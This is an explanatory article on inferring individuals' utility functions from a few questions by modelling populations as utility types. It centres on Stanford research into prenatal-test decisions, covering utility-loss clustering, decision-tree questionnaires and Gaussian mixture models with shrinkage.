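# Inferring a person's preferences from a few questions by modelling users as utility types

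## What it costs to learn one person's utilities, and what a type is

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions, usually so that somebody else can recommend a decision. In decision theory, the result is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the person prefers the option with the highest expected value. Eliciting these numbers from one person can take hours. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to shorten the interview by assuming that a population contains a few types of people, with similar utility functions within each type. They learn the types from people who have completed the long interview, then ask a new person only enough questions to identify their type and where their utilities fall within it.

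Researchers at Stanford University developed the idea while studying how pregnant women choose a prenatal test. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) sorted women's utility functions into groups. Chajewska and Koller (2000) built a statistical model of such groups in *Utilities as Random Variables*. Related models also appear in market research, recommender systems and, more recently, the training of AI systems on human judgements.

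### Utilities, and how to measure one

An outcome is a full description of how things turn out, in as much detail as the person cares about. A strategy is a plan that covers what to do after each piece of news, for instance "take the early test; if the result is normal, continue the pregnancy; if not, terminate it". The strategy and the person's circumstances (here, the mother's age) together fix a probability for every outcome. Write u(o) for the utility of outcome o, s for the strategy and h for the circumstances. Expected utility is then a probability-weighted average,

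EU(s | h) = Σ P(o | h, s) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o,

and the best strategy for the person is whichever one makes this number largest.

Utilities have no natural unit. Doubling them all, or adding five to each, leaves every comparison between strategies unchanged. Comparing one woman's utilities with another's therefore requires fixing two points on the scale, by convention 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. In the prenatal work, the best outcome is a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy, with the mother knowing throughout that the baby is unaffected. The worst is the mother's own death. Chajewska and colleagues explain that death is included because analysts presume it is equally bad for everyone. The comparisons between women in this literature depend on that presumption, which no interview could confirm.

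The usual way to place an outcome between 0 and 1 is the standard gamble. For example, an interviewer asks a woman to choose between the certainty of a miscarriage followed later by a successful pregnancy, and a lottery that gives the best outcome (utility 1) with probability p and death (utility 0) with probability 1 − p. She takes the lottery at p = 0.99 and 0.95 but refuses it at 0.90. Further questions narrow the range until, at p = 0.92, she cannot choose. The lottery's utility is then 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.92, so the certain outcome also has a utility of 0.92 for her.

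The number is invented but plausible. Kuppermann, Feeny and colleagues (1999), in *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice*, put standard gambles to 72 women in San Francisco and found mean utilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for pregnancy losses followed by a later birth, and 0.84 to 0.86 for losses without one. Taken literally, a utility of 0.85 means that a woman would accept a 15% risk of death for an 85% chance of the best outcome. People may not really mean this. Another common method, the visual analogue scale, asks the person to mark a point on a line between the worst and the best outcome, and it gives very different numbers. Chajewska and Koller had answers from the same women by both methods and kept them in two separate databases.

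Measuring one utility takes several questions. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) describe how the interviewer repeats the question with different values of p, most often lowering it in small steps, until the person's preference switches. The final number depends partly on which sequence of values the interviewer uses. People also make the most errors when p is near their point of indifference, which is the value the interviewer is trying to find.

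The logit choice rule is a standard way to write down this kind of error. It makes the odds of choosing option A over option B grow exponentially with the difference in utility:

odds of A over B = exp(β × (u(A) − u(B))),

or, as a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B)))). The constant β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 0 the person flips a coin, and at a very large β she almost never picks the worse option. With β = 20, a woman who values two outcomes at 0.92 and 0.85 picks the better one about 80% of the time (the odds are e^1.4, roughly 4 to 1). If the utilities are 0.92 and 0.91, that falls to about 55%. For pairs of options statisticians know the rule as the Bradley-Terry model. It lets a researcher estimate utilities from ordinary choices, with no lottery over death in the question. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and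 diagnosis* is a recent Canadian example of a choice experiment in this same field, with strategies that differ in detection rate, false positives, miscarriage risk and cost.

### The prenatal-testing decision

Much of the early work on types uses one medical decision and one set of interviews. A pregnant woman can find out whether the fetus has Down's syndrome by chorionic villus sampling (CVS), from about the tenth week, or by amniocentesis, normally in the second trimester. Either test can cause a miscarriage. *Screening for Down Syndrome*, a 1996 chapter by the US Preventive Services Task Force, gives fetal loss rates of 0.5–0.8% for amniocentesis and 1.0–1.5% for CVS. It also describes diagnostic error as slightly more likely with CVS, whereas Chajewska and Koller describe CVS as the more accurate test.

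The risks have since come down. *Risk of miscarriage following amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling*, a 2019 meta-analysis, puts the added risk at 0.30% for amniocentesis and 0.20% for CVS, and close to zero when the comparison group has the same risk profile. The women's utilities are still usable, because they rate outcomes regardless of how likely those outcomes are. But the expected utility formula also uses the probabilities, so the strategies that the Stanford papers recommend reflect the medicine of the 1990s.

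Chajewska and Koller describe each outcome by five attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Test | none, CVS, amniocentesis |
| Fetus | normal, Down's syndrome |
| Loss of the pregnancy | none, miscarriage, elective termination |
| Knowledge of the fetus's status | none, accurate, inaccurate |
| Later successful pregnancy | yes, no |

Multiplying out, 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 gives 108 outcomes. After simplifying and striking out the very unlikely ones they were left with 66. (For the same five attributes Chajewska, Koller and Parr count "more than 70".)

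The interviews came from a medical study, *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, in which Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997) questioned 121 pregnant women who were choosing between the two tests. The database that Miriam Kuppermann shared with the Stanford group was smaller, covering 70 women and 22 outcomes for each. Some women had left answers out, so Chajewska and colleagues used the 55 utility functions with no missing values. The two papers of 2000 used those of the 51 women who had completed the whole interview by both methods. Even those 51 had valued only 22 of the 66 outcomes in the later model, and Chajewska and Koller had to treat the rest as missing.

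The reason is time. Kuppermann told Chajewska and Koller that her interviews covered around 10 outcomes an hour. At that speed, 22 outcomes take a little over two hours, 66 take more than six and a half, and all 108 take nearly eleven. Other experienced interviewers told them that people tire and become much more likely to give inconsistent answers after the first few questions. This claim appears in a footnote that gives no error rates, but 19 of the 70 women did not complete the actual interview, which also suggests that long interviews tire people.

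### Three ways to ask less

The approach that takes the least effort is to use one utility function for everybody. According to Chajewska, Koller and Parr, clinicians often did this, which led to the blanket recommendation of prenatal testing for women over 35. *Down Syndrome*, a review for family physicians, explains the choice of age. At 35, the chance that a second-trimester fetus has Down's syndrome is about 1 in 270, close to the 1 in 200 risk of losing the pregnancy through amniocentesis.

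A rule like this depends on a utility judgement. Suppose, crudely, that only two bad outcomes count, a miscarriage caused by the test and the birth of a child with Down's syndrome, and ignore the harm of a termination to the woman. Testing at 35 is then worthwhile if she regards the birth as at least 270/200 = 1.35 times as bad as the miscarriage. A woman who regards the birth as twice as bad as the miscarriage should test once her risk reaches 1 in 400, well before 35, while one who regards it as half as bad should wait until her risk reaches 1 in 100. Kuppermann, Feeny and colleagues found that women's answers to the gambles varied substantially, and concluded that testing policies should take account of each woman's preferences.

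A different response keeps the individual but looks for a simplifying structure inside her utility function. If somebody's utility for a holiday is just a sum of one term for the cost, one for the weather and one for the hotel, an interviewer can ask about each in turn and never needs to go through the combinations. A sum of this kind over the five prenatal attributes would need 9 numbers instead of 108. (One baseline, plus one number for each value of an attribute beyond its first: 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.)

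People's utilities don't seem to add up this way. Chajewska and Koller report that earlier researchers looked for additive structure in databases of utility functions and rarely found it. In the prenatal case, the value of one attribute depends on another, which a simple sum can't represent. A woman who has miscarried will generally prefer to be able to have a successful pregnancy later, but a woman who has just had a healthy baby may or may not want another. Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues tested a closely related assumption, that a person's scores for whole sequences of events follow from her scores for the separate states. The separate scores predicted the group's mean scores decently, with regressions explaining 82–85% of the variance in visual analogue scores, but they did not predict individuals' scores well. The researchers advised asking each patient about the whole sequences,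 which again requires a long interview.

The remaining option is to use other people's utility functions. If earlier patients have already given theirs, we don't have to start from nothing with a new patient, because most conceivable utility functions are very rare. This approach can be combined with looking for structure, as Chajewska and Koller did by letting each type have its own structure.

### What a type is

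Chajewska and Koller assume that the population divides into disjoint subpopulations, or types, such that "the utility functions of the individuals of each type are statistically similar". An unobserved variable T represents a person's type. The researcher starts with a prior, which is the probability of each type before the person has answered any questions. If 60% of the population belongs to type 1, a newcomer's prior probability of being type 1 is 60%. The researcher then uses the newcomer's answers to update the prior to a posterior. People of the same type can have different utility functions, so even knowing T for certain would leave a range of possible utility functions.

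Utility loss is the usual measure of how much a wrong guess matters. It is the expected utility that a person forgoes when an adviser works from a utility function other than her own. Suppose Anna's utilities give 0.96 for testing and 0.90 for not testing, while Beth's give 0.94 and 0.95. If an adviser uses Beth's utility function for Anna, Anna goes without the test and loses 0.06. If the adviser uses Anna's for Beth, Beth has the test and loses only 0.01. On a scale where death is 0 and the best outcome is 1, Anna's loss is as bad for her as swapping the best outcome for a lottery with a 6% chance of death. Two people who disagree about nearly everything can advise each other without loss if the same strategy is best for both.

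With that in hand it is possible to pull apart three claims that tend to travel together under the word "type".

The boldest interpretation of a type is that people fall into real groups, which existed before anyone fitted a model. Chajewska and Koller lean towards this view. They tried models with one, two and three types on the prenatal data, and the three-type model scored best in both databases. They took this as support for the hypothesis that "different subpopulations exist", but warned that the database was too small to treat the fitted models as the true structure of women's utilities. Three was also the largest number of types they tried, so a model with more might have scored better. And a model with several bell curves (Gaussians) will beat a model with one whenever the data are lopsided, even if the population contains no separate groups. Utilities clustered near their maximum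 of 1 may well be lopsided.

A more modest claim is that a few types approximate people well, whether or not the types are real. Chajewska, Koller and Parr cite the result that a mixture of Gaussians can approximate any probability density as closely as one likes. Because this holds for any population, it isn't evidence about this one, and the number of Gaussians needed may be large. Whether a few are enough has to be tested on data. With 51 women, Chajewska, Koller and Parr judged that they could not reliably learn such a complex model, so their experiments used a single Gaussian with no correlations between outcomes.

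The least demanding claim is that a few types are enough for a given decision, and the evidence for it is more direct. In the simplified prenatal model of Chajewska and colleagues, a woman could follow any of 18 strategies, but only four were best for any of the 55 women at every age considered. Women who shared a best strategy sometimes had very different utility functions. So four groups can be enough for this decision even if they describe the women poorly.

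If a type's central utility function is within ε of a person's own on every outcome, then every strategy's expected utility is off by at most ε. She therefore loses at most 2ε of utility by following the type's best strategy, since the type's function may put that strategy ε too high and her own best one ε too low. So good approximation guarantees good advice, but a type can give good advice without approximating its members' utilities well, as the diverse groups in the prenatal data show. Finding real kinds of people doesn't guarantee good approximation either, since people within a kind may still differ a great deal.

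Types that are only good enough for making one decision are also specific to that decision. The same four strategies came up at every age, but the sizes of the groups changed, and for some women the best strategy was different in each age group even though their utilities had not changed. The lower miscarriage risks of 2019 would change the groups again, even with the same interview data.

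## Grouping utility functions by the decision they lead to

Chajewska and colleagues built their 1998 method on types that hold for only one decision. They start from a database of complete utility functions and group two functions together when a single strategy serves both people well. Then they build a short questionnaire that places a new patient in one of the groups. She gets the strategy that suits one chosen member of her group, without anyone measuring her own utilities in full.

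### A distance measured in lost utility

Grouping utility functions requires a measure of how far apart two of them are. If each function is a point with one coordinate per outcome, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points gives every outcome equal weight, even though some outcomes affect a decision more than others. A miscarriage is much less likely than a healthy birth, so the same disagreement about its utility changes a strategy's expected utility by much less. As *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out, the utility of an outcome that cannot happen in the situation has no bearing on the decision.

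Chajewska and colleagues therefore measure distance by utility loss. Write s*(u, h) for the strategy that is best under utility function u for a patient in circumstances h. If her true function is u and her adviser works from v, she loses

UL(u, v | h) = EU_u(s*(u, h) | h) − EU_u(s*(v, h) | h).

Both terms use her own function u, and the other function v matters only through the strategy it selects. The loss is asymmetric, as it was for Anna and Beth. That suits the purpose, since one person's function will serve to advise many others. For grouping, however, the researchers wanted a symmetric measure, so they averaged the two losses:

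d(u, v | h) = ½ × [UL(u, v | h) + UL(v, u | h)].

A small example shows how much this changes. Take three outcomes, o1, o2 and o3, with death as the zero of the scale but not among them. Plan 1 gives the outcomes with probabilities (0.90, 0.10, 0) and plan 2 with probabilities (0.85, 0, 0.15). Three users have these utilities:

| User | Utilities of o1, o2, o3 | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Best plan | Loss under the other plan |
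|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 2 | 0.020 |
| b | 1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.925 | 2 | 0.015 |
| c | 1, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.950 | 0.940 | 1 | 0.010 |

By Euclidean distance, a is closer to c (they differ by 0.2 on one outcome) than to b (√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5). But plan 2 is best under both a and b, so choosing a plan with one in place of the other loses no utility, and their utility-loss distance is 0. The utility-loss distance is (0.020 + 0.010)/2 = 0.015 between a and c, and (0.015 + 0.010)/2 = 0.0125 between b and c.

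These three numbers break the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The route from a to c through b is 0 + 0.0125, which is less than the direct 0.015. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that their measure breaks this rule and is therefore not a metric. Their grouping algorithm doesn't need a metric, but the groups it produces aren't necessarily compact clusters of similar people.

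### Merging the groups and picking a prototype

The algorithm is hierarchical agglomerative clustering. It starts with each utility function in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until a chosen number remain. The distance from a merged cluster to any other cluster is the average of its two parts' distances to that cluster, weighted by the number of utility functions in each part.

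Of the three users above, a and b merge first, at distance 0. The new cluster lies (0.015 + 0.0125)/2 = 0.01375 from c. If the program stops at two clusters, every user can have their best plan. Under plain distance, a and c would merge first, and one of them would get the wrong plan.

Each cluster then needs a prototype, the member whose utility function stands in for everybody's. The program scores each candidate by adding up what the other members would lose if they followed the candidate's best strategy, and picks the lowest total. Suppose all three users had ended up in one cluster. With a or b as prototype everyone follows plan 2 and only c loses, by 0.010. With c as prototype everyone follows plan 1, and the losses add up to 0.035. So the prototype is a or b. (One formula in the paper has the two functions in the reverse order, which would add up the candidate's own losses from following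 the others. The listing of the algorithm has the order that fits the purpose.)

All of this depends on h, which in the simplified prenatal model is just the mother's age. Chajewska and colleagues considered averaging the distance over ages, weighted by how common each age is, but decided against it because an average can hide a serious error in a rare situation, and in medicine patients in rare situations need the right strategy too. They cluster separately for each age, either in advance or once the patient has given hers. Each clustering can use the whole database because they assume that a woman's utilities don't depend on her age.

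### A questionnaire of yes/no questions

Chajewska and colleagues build a decision tree to assign each new patient to a cluster. The tree is a branching questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question and each endpoint names a cluster. Comparing the patient with every prototype would require her complete utility function, which the method is meant to avoid.

The tree contains two kinds of question. A preference question asks whether she prefers one outcome to another. A lottery question asks whether she prefers a given outcome for certain to a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability c and death with probability 1 − c. Both need only a yes or no, which makes them easier to answer than a full standard gamble.

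The program chooses questions by measuring how mixed the clusters are among the women who would reach a given point in the tree. It uses entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of those women who belong to cluster i. Entropy is zero when they all belong to one cluster and highest when they are spread evenly across the clusters. The program picks the question that reduces entropy most on average over the two answers, splits the women by their answers, and repeats this in each group until all its members belong to the same cluster.

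In the example, a and b form one cluster and c forms the other. All three rank the outcomes o1, o3, o2, so no preference question distinguishes them. No single lottery question isolates c either, because c's utility for o2 equals a's, and its utility for o3 lies between b's and a's. Isolating c takes two questions, the first of which can offer o2 for certain against a lottery at 0.3. User b takes the lottery and gets plan 2. Users a and c take the sure outcome, and a second question, offering o3 for certain against a lottery at 0.7, separates them.

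The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 are at the midpoints of gaps in the users' utilities. Chajewska and colleagues also look for gaps, and rule out any cut-off where the values on either side are very close, because a patient whose own utility is near the cut-off would find the question hard and answer unreliably.

New patients may not resemble anyone in the database. In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (1998, online 2013), Vu Ha and Peter Haddawy of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee object that the prototype a patient receives then depends on the order of the questions.

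The example supports them. Suppose a new user d has utilities (1, 0.2, 0.6), so plan 2 is worth 0.94 to her and plan 1 is worth 0.92. In the tree just described, she takes the lottery at the first question and correctly gets plan 2. Another tree, which also sorts the original three users perfectly, opens with o3 against a lottery at 0.7 and reduces the entropy by exactly as much. Users b, c and d would all take that lottery, and a follow-up question on o3 at 0.55 would then separate b from c. User d would answer like c, get plan 1, and lose 0.02.

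Ha and Haddawy propose comparing all of the patient's answers at once with every stored utility function and using the closest one, so the order of a given set of answers makes no difference. They also object that the Stanford method needs a database of complete utility functions, whereas theirs allows incomplete ones. This objection has some merit, because 15 of the 70 women in the Stanford database had left answers out.

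To limit the damage from misplaced patients, Chajewska and colleagues proposed, as future work, calculating the worst possible loss at each endpoint of the tree. The answers that lead to an endpoint confine a patient's utilities to a region with flat sides. For a fixed recommendation, the loss is largest at one of the region's corners, so only the corners need checking. In the example, a patient who takes the lottery at the first question has a utility below 0.3 for o2 and anywhere from 0 to 1 for o3. Plan 2 does worst at the corner (0.3, 0), where it gives 0.85 and plan 1 gives 0.93, so the bound is 0.08. That is several times the most that a, b or c could lose, so it would be worth asking about o3 before recommending a plan. Chajewska, Koller and Parr later criticised the 1998 method for offering no guarantee about the remaining loss. Their own method estimates that loss to decide when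 to stop asking questions.

### Results for 55 women

The researchers tried the method on the 55 complete utility functions from the prenatal interviews. They calculated results for a teenager, for women of 25, 35 and 45, and for an average patient, each time combining all 55 utility functions with the probabilities for that kind of patient.

The 18 strategies in their model already excluded senseless ones, such as testing after a termination. Since only four of the 18 were best for anyone, the functions fell into four clusters at each age, with a distance of 0 between all members. Chajewska and colleagues describe the women behind each strategy roughly as follows:

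- Strategy 1, which for a teenager amounts to having no test, suits women who are relatively unworried about having a child with Down's syndrome.
- Strategy 2 suits women who fear that outcome and the termination of a healthy pregnancy equally.
- Strategy 3 suits a woman who greatly fears terminating a healthy pregnancy and also puts a very high value on knowing early.
- Strategy 4 suits women who are very averse to the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

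They call these descriptions "very crude approximations".

The paper prints two of the questionnaires. The one for teenagers takes at most six questions and the one for 45-year-olds at most five, whereas a full interview measures 22 utilities, each of which takes several questions. The questions also differ sensibly with age. For teenagers, the most important one is about having a child with Down's syndrome after no test, and it appears at three cut-offs. The chance of this outcome is so small at that age that only an extreme view of it should change the usual advice. At 45, the answers about termination and miscarriage matter more.

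To test whether a short questionnaire gives good advice to women who weren't used to build it, the researchers repeatedly built clusters and trees from part of the database and measured the utility loss for women they had held back. Averaged over 10,000 runs, the loss fell steadily as they built from more women's data. It was lower for teenagers and for women of 25 and 35 than for 45-year-olds and the average patient. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that the best strategy at 45 is more sensitive to small differences in utility because bad outcomes are more likely.

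That explanation also makes the good results for younger women a little less impressive. If the chance of an affected birth is 1 in 1,000, two women whose utilities for it differ by 0.3 differ by only 0.0003 in expected utility. At 1 in 30, they differ by 0.01. So part of the low loss at younger ages probably comes from the rarity of affected births, and would remain even if the questionnaire often put women in the wrong group. The share of women who got the right strategy would help to separate this effect from accurate grouping, but the researchers scored the trees by utility loss.

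The tree may also overfit, meaning that it picks up chance features of these particular 55 women. With 22 outcomes, the program can choose among 231 preference questions and up to 1,210 lottery questions, so some will separate the 55 women neatly by luck. Chajewska and colleagues note that a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree. They expected clustering first to help, but had not studied this in depth.

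When each woman was tested against a tree built from all the others, the loss was lowest with more than four clusters, even though there were only four strategies to recommend. With too many clusters, the loss rose again because of overfitting.

Their explanation is that the clusters follow strategies while the tree divides up utilities. For example, users a and b share a plan, but the tree reaches them through different answers, with c in between, so separate labels for a and b match the tree better than a joint one. However, the distance can't be used to divide such a group, because users who share a best strategy are all at distance 0 from one another. Under the published algorithm, the extra clusters therefore depend on how the program breaks ties. A measure that also included the utilities themselves would provide a basis for dividing these users.

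*Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies* (2024) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning, where programs learn how to act from rewards, and also varies the number of groups. In its experiments, 25 simulated users with different goals share a limited number of policies (rules for how to act), ranging from one for everybody to one each. The experiments also assign users to policies at random, as a baseline that any sensible grouping should beat.

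### Types for a decision and types of people

The four strategies don't imply four kinds of women, because utilities vary within a cluster and because the probabilities alone can rule out most strategies, whatever the people are like.

We can add a third plan to the example, with probabilities (0.87, 0.05, 0.08). The average of plans 1 and 2 is (0.875, 0.05, 0.075), which gives o1 a slightly higher probability and o3 a slightly lower one. Anyone who prefers o1 to o3 therefore does better with at least one of the first two plans than with the third. Plan 3 would be best for nobody in a survey of a million such people, but that result would not show how similar their preferences are.

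Chajewska, Koller and Parr prove a related result. When only one utility varies, the expected utility of each strategy is a straight line, so each strategy can be best over at most one range of that utility's values. The number of strategies that are ever best is no larger than the number of branching points and endpoints in the diagram of the decision, while the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the diagram's size. The proof makes no assumption about the population, so judging whether four out of 18 reflects something about these women's preferences would require comparing it with the number of strategies that are best for utility functions drawn at random. The 1998 paper reports no such comparison.

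Groups of this kind also come apart when the probabilities move. In the example, keep plan 1 as it is and change only the chance of o3 under plan 2, with o1 making up the rest:

| Chance of o3 under plan 2 | Plan 2 is best for | Plan 1 is best for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | a, b, c | nobody |
| 0.15 | a, b | c |
| 0.20 | a | b, c |
| 0.30 | nobody | a, b, c |

User b is grouped with a when the probability is 0.15 and with c when it is 0.20, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In the prenatal model, a patient's age can change her group in the same way, because it changes the probability of Down's syndrome. Age made no difference for women who had the same best strategy at every age. Chajewska and colleagues expect this of women with extreme views about having a disabled child.

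Recalculating the clusters is easy as long as the utilities stay the same, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Chajewska, Koller and Parr also assumed that utilities don't change with age, citing the small size of their database. They add that, according to practitioners, a woman who knows a child with Down's syndrome is more likely to rate such an outcome as less desirable. Chajewska and Koller mention earlier work in which people who had lived through an outcome tended to give it a higher utility than people who only imagined it. Older women have had more time for both kinds of experience. If their utilities differ for that reason, making new clusters for 45-year-olds would require interviewing women of that age.

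Ha and Haddawy avoid the dependence on a particular decision by using a different distance, the probability that two people would rank two randomly chosen alternatives differently. If the alternatives are lotteries over the outcomes, this distance is a true metric, and it is zero only when two people agree about every possible lottery. Users a and b would no longer count as identical. (If the alternatives are just the three outcomes, all three users are at distance 0, because they rank them in the same order.)

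The evidence for it in their paper is weak. They recorded 10 graduate students' preferences over 50 films, then replayed one student's interview and checked whether the set of closest matches shrank towards her own record. It did, but her record was already in the database, so the test shows only that the method can identify someone whose preferences have already been recorded. The sequel, *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013), a 2001 paper that also went online in 2013, provides somewhat better evidence. It reports that a film recommender was more accurate with this distance than with the usual correlation between users' ratings.

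A distance over all lotteries counts disagreements that will never matter to the patient. Ha and colleagues therefore also define a version that covers only the available alternatives, though they call the choice of which ones to include "a subtle issue". With only plans 1 and 2 available, the distance between a and b is 0 again. This version still differs from utility loss because it measures only how often two people disagree, so a near-tie between two plans counts as much as a choice with a great deal at stake.

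In 2000, Chajewska and Koller moved away from decision-based groups and defined types by people's utilities alone. These types don't need rebuilding when a test becomes safer or a patient is older, as long as the utilities don't change. But the researcher has to model differences between people that may not affect the decision at hand, with only the same few dozen interviews as data.

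## A population's utilities as a mixture of types

Chajewska and Koller treat a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable, whereas decision analysts usually treat it as a fixed number that an interviewer has to measure. Like a new patient's blood pressure, the utility has a probability distribution before anyone measures it. They estimate this distribution from a database of earlier interviews and use it as the prior for the next patient. A single bell curve may describe a population badly if its members want very different things, so they give each type of person its own bell curve.

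### From a type to a set of answers

The model is generative, meaning that it sets out a random process that could have produced the database. For each person the process has four steps:

1. Draw a type t, with probability P(T = t).
2. Draw a list of weights W from that type's Gaussian, which has mean μ_t and covariance matrix Σ_t.
3. Compute the person's utilities as A_t W, where A_t is a fixed grid of numbers with one row per outcome and one column per weight.
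4. Add random noise with mean 0 and variance σ_t² to each utility, which gives the answers in the database.

The covariance matrix describes the variation within a type, giving the variance of each weight and how each pair of weights varies together. The noise in step 4 represents errors in the interview. The database contains only the answers, so the analyst has to infer the rest.

Step 4 makes the errors independent, but in real interviews they probably aren't. If the way an interviewer varies p raises all of a woman's answers, the model has no term for this shared error and will treat it as part of her utilities.

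In the simplest version, the weights are the utilities. The prenatal model would then have 66 weights, and each type's covariance matrix would contain 2,211 different numbers. Chajewska and Koller reduce both counts by looking for structure in the utility function.

### Factored utility functions

A utility function is factored if it is a sum of smaller functions, called subutilities, that each depend on only some of the attributes. The simplest case is an additive function, which has one subutility per attribute.

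*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013; a 1995 conference paper that went online in 2013) gives a small example of a utility function that isn't additive. A person has a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for healthy and poor, 1 for sick and wealthy, and 0 for sick and poor. Wealth adds 3 to her utility if she is healthy but only 1 if she is sick, so no sum of a health term and a wealth term can produce these four numbers.

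This matters when she chooses between lotteries. Suppose one lottery gives each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4, and another gives "healthy and wealthy" or "sick and poor" with probability 1/2 each. Both offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so they would have equal value under an additive function. To her, the first is worth 2 and the second 2.5.

Chajewska and Koller write such functions as weighted sums of fixed patterns. Let h be +1 if the person is healthy and −1 if she is sick, and let m be +1 if she is wealthy and −1 if she is poor. Her utility function is then

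u = 2 + 1.5h + 1m + 0.5hm.

The numbers 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 are her weights W. The row of A_t for "healthy and poor" is (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives 2 + 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 2, her utility for that outcome. An additive type has no hm column. The additive function closest to hers gives 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so it is off by 0.5 for every outcome. In the model, that 0.5 would count as noise. An analyst who chooses too simple a structure can therefore mistake a real preference for an interview error.

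A utility function can have some structure without being fully additive. In the prenatal case, it might have the form f(fetus, loss) + g(loss, later pregnancy). For a fixed value of loss, the fetus's status and the chance of a later pregnancy then contribute separately to the utility. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence. They prove that, for any utility function, a graph whose nodes are the attributes can show exactly which of these independencies hold.

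Chajewska and Koller also allow factorisations that don't correspond to any simple statement about independence, such as a sum over the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A). It would be hard to ask a patient whether her preferences have this form, but learning the structure from a database makes the question unnecessary.

Splitting a utility function into subutilities can greatly reduce the number of values an analyst has to ask for. Four attributes, A to D, with three values each give 81 outcomes. Chajewska and Koller count 17 weights for a utility function with one subutility that depends on A, another on B and C, and a third on C and D. An analyst who knows that a person's utilities have this structure could ask her to value 17 well-chosen outcomes and, if her answers contain no noise, calculate her utilities for the other 64.

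The subutilities are hard to interpret because, as *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out, there are infinitely many ways to split the same utility function. In the prenatal example, we could add 0.1 to f and subtract 0.1 from g whenever there is a miscarriage, and every total would stay the same. So f alone doesn't measure how a woman feels about the fetus and the loss. Chajewska and Koller's weights avoid this ambiguity because each pattern that depends only on the loss appears once, however many subutilities involve the loss.

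Each type can have its own factorisation because people may differ in which attributes interact for them. A woman who wants another child may find a miscarriage much worse if she can't conceive again. A woman who considers her family complete may not care about a later pregnancy, whether or not she miscarries. Only the first woman's utility function needs a joint term for miscarriage and later pregnancy, but a single structure for both women would have to include that term for everybody.

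### Estimating a user's weights

Suppose the analyst already knows the types and wants to estimate one person's weights from her answers u. By Bayes' rule, the probability of weights w within type t is proportional to the probability of her answers given w, times the probability of w in that type. Both are Gaussian, so taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of squares. The most probable w is the one that minimises

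‖A_t w − u‖² / (2σ_t²) + ½ (w − μ_t)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (w − μ_t).

The first term is the penalty for missing her answers and the second is the penalty for straying from the type's mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŵ = (A_tᵀA_t / σ_t² + Σ_t⁻¹)⁻¹ (A_tᵀu / σ_t² + Σ_t⁻¹μ_t).

If there is only one outcome, its utility is the only weight, and the estimate is an average of the answer and the type mean, each weighted by one over its variance. Statisticians call this shrinkage because the estimate moves from the raw answer towards the mean.

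For example, a population might have two equally common types, with mean utilities of 0.6 and 0.2 for some outcome. Utilities within each type have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in users' answers has a standard deviation of 0.2. A new user answers 0.9. The type mean and the answer are each weighted by the inverse of their variance, which is 1/0.01 = 100 for the type mean and 1/0.04 = 25 for the answer, so the answer gets a fifth of the total weight. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 if the user belongs to the first type, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 if they belong to the second.

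The same answer is also evidence of the person's type. Answers from people of one type vary around its mean with variance 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The likelihood of an answer of 0.9 is proportional to exp(−0.3² / 0.1) = e^−0.9 under the first type and exp(−0.7² / 0.1) = e^−4.9 under the second. The odds favour the first type by e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so its posterior probability is about 0.98. Averaging over both types with their posterior probabilities gives an estimate of about 0.65.

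In this example, an answer of 0.9 leads to an estimate of only 0.65 because the noise is twice as large as the real differences between people of the same type. Most of the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 is therefore probably error.

An answer of 0.4 would have left the two types equally likely, with estimates of 0.56 and 0.24. Their average is also 0.4, but few people really have that utility because it is two standard deviations from both type means. An analyst who kept only the average would miss this.

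One answer can also change the estimate for an outcome the user wasn't asked about. Suppose a second outcome has mean utilities of 0.8 and 0.5 in the two types, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 with the first outcome within each type. Before any questions, its estimated utility is 0.65. After the user answers 0.9 for the first outcome, the estimates are 0.83 for the first type and 0.57 for the second, and their average, weighted by the probability of each type, is 0.825. Most of the increase comes from learning the user's type, since the within-type correlation adds only 0.03 to the first type's mean.

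Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate for most people and less accurate for a few. In the example, if we know that a user belongs to the first type, the average squared error is 0.008 with shrinkage and 0.04 if we take answers at face value. But for a user of this type whose true utility is 0.9, the average squared error with shrinkage is about 0.059. Shrinkage increases the error when a user's true utility is more than about 0.245 from the type mean, which is the case for roughly 1 in 70 users of this type.

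Chajewska and Koller compared the two kinds of estimate on artificial data, where they knew the true weights. The error was lower with shrinkage and fell faster as they learned from more people. This was a favourable test, because they gave the program that learned the weights the correct structure and generated the data from the model itself. Real users may fit no type well, and Chajewska and Koller suggest asking such people extra questions.

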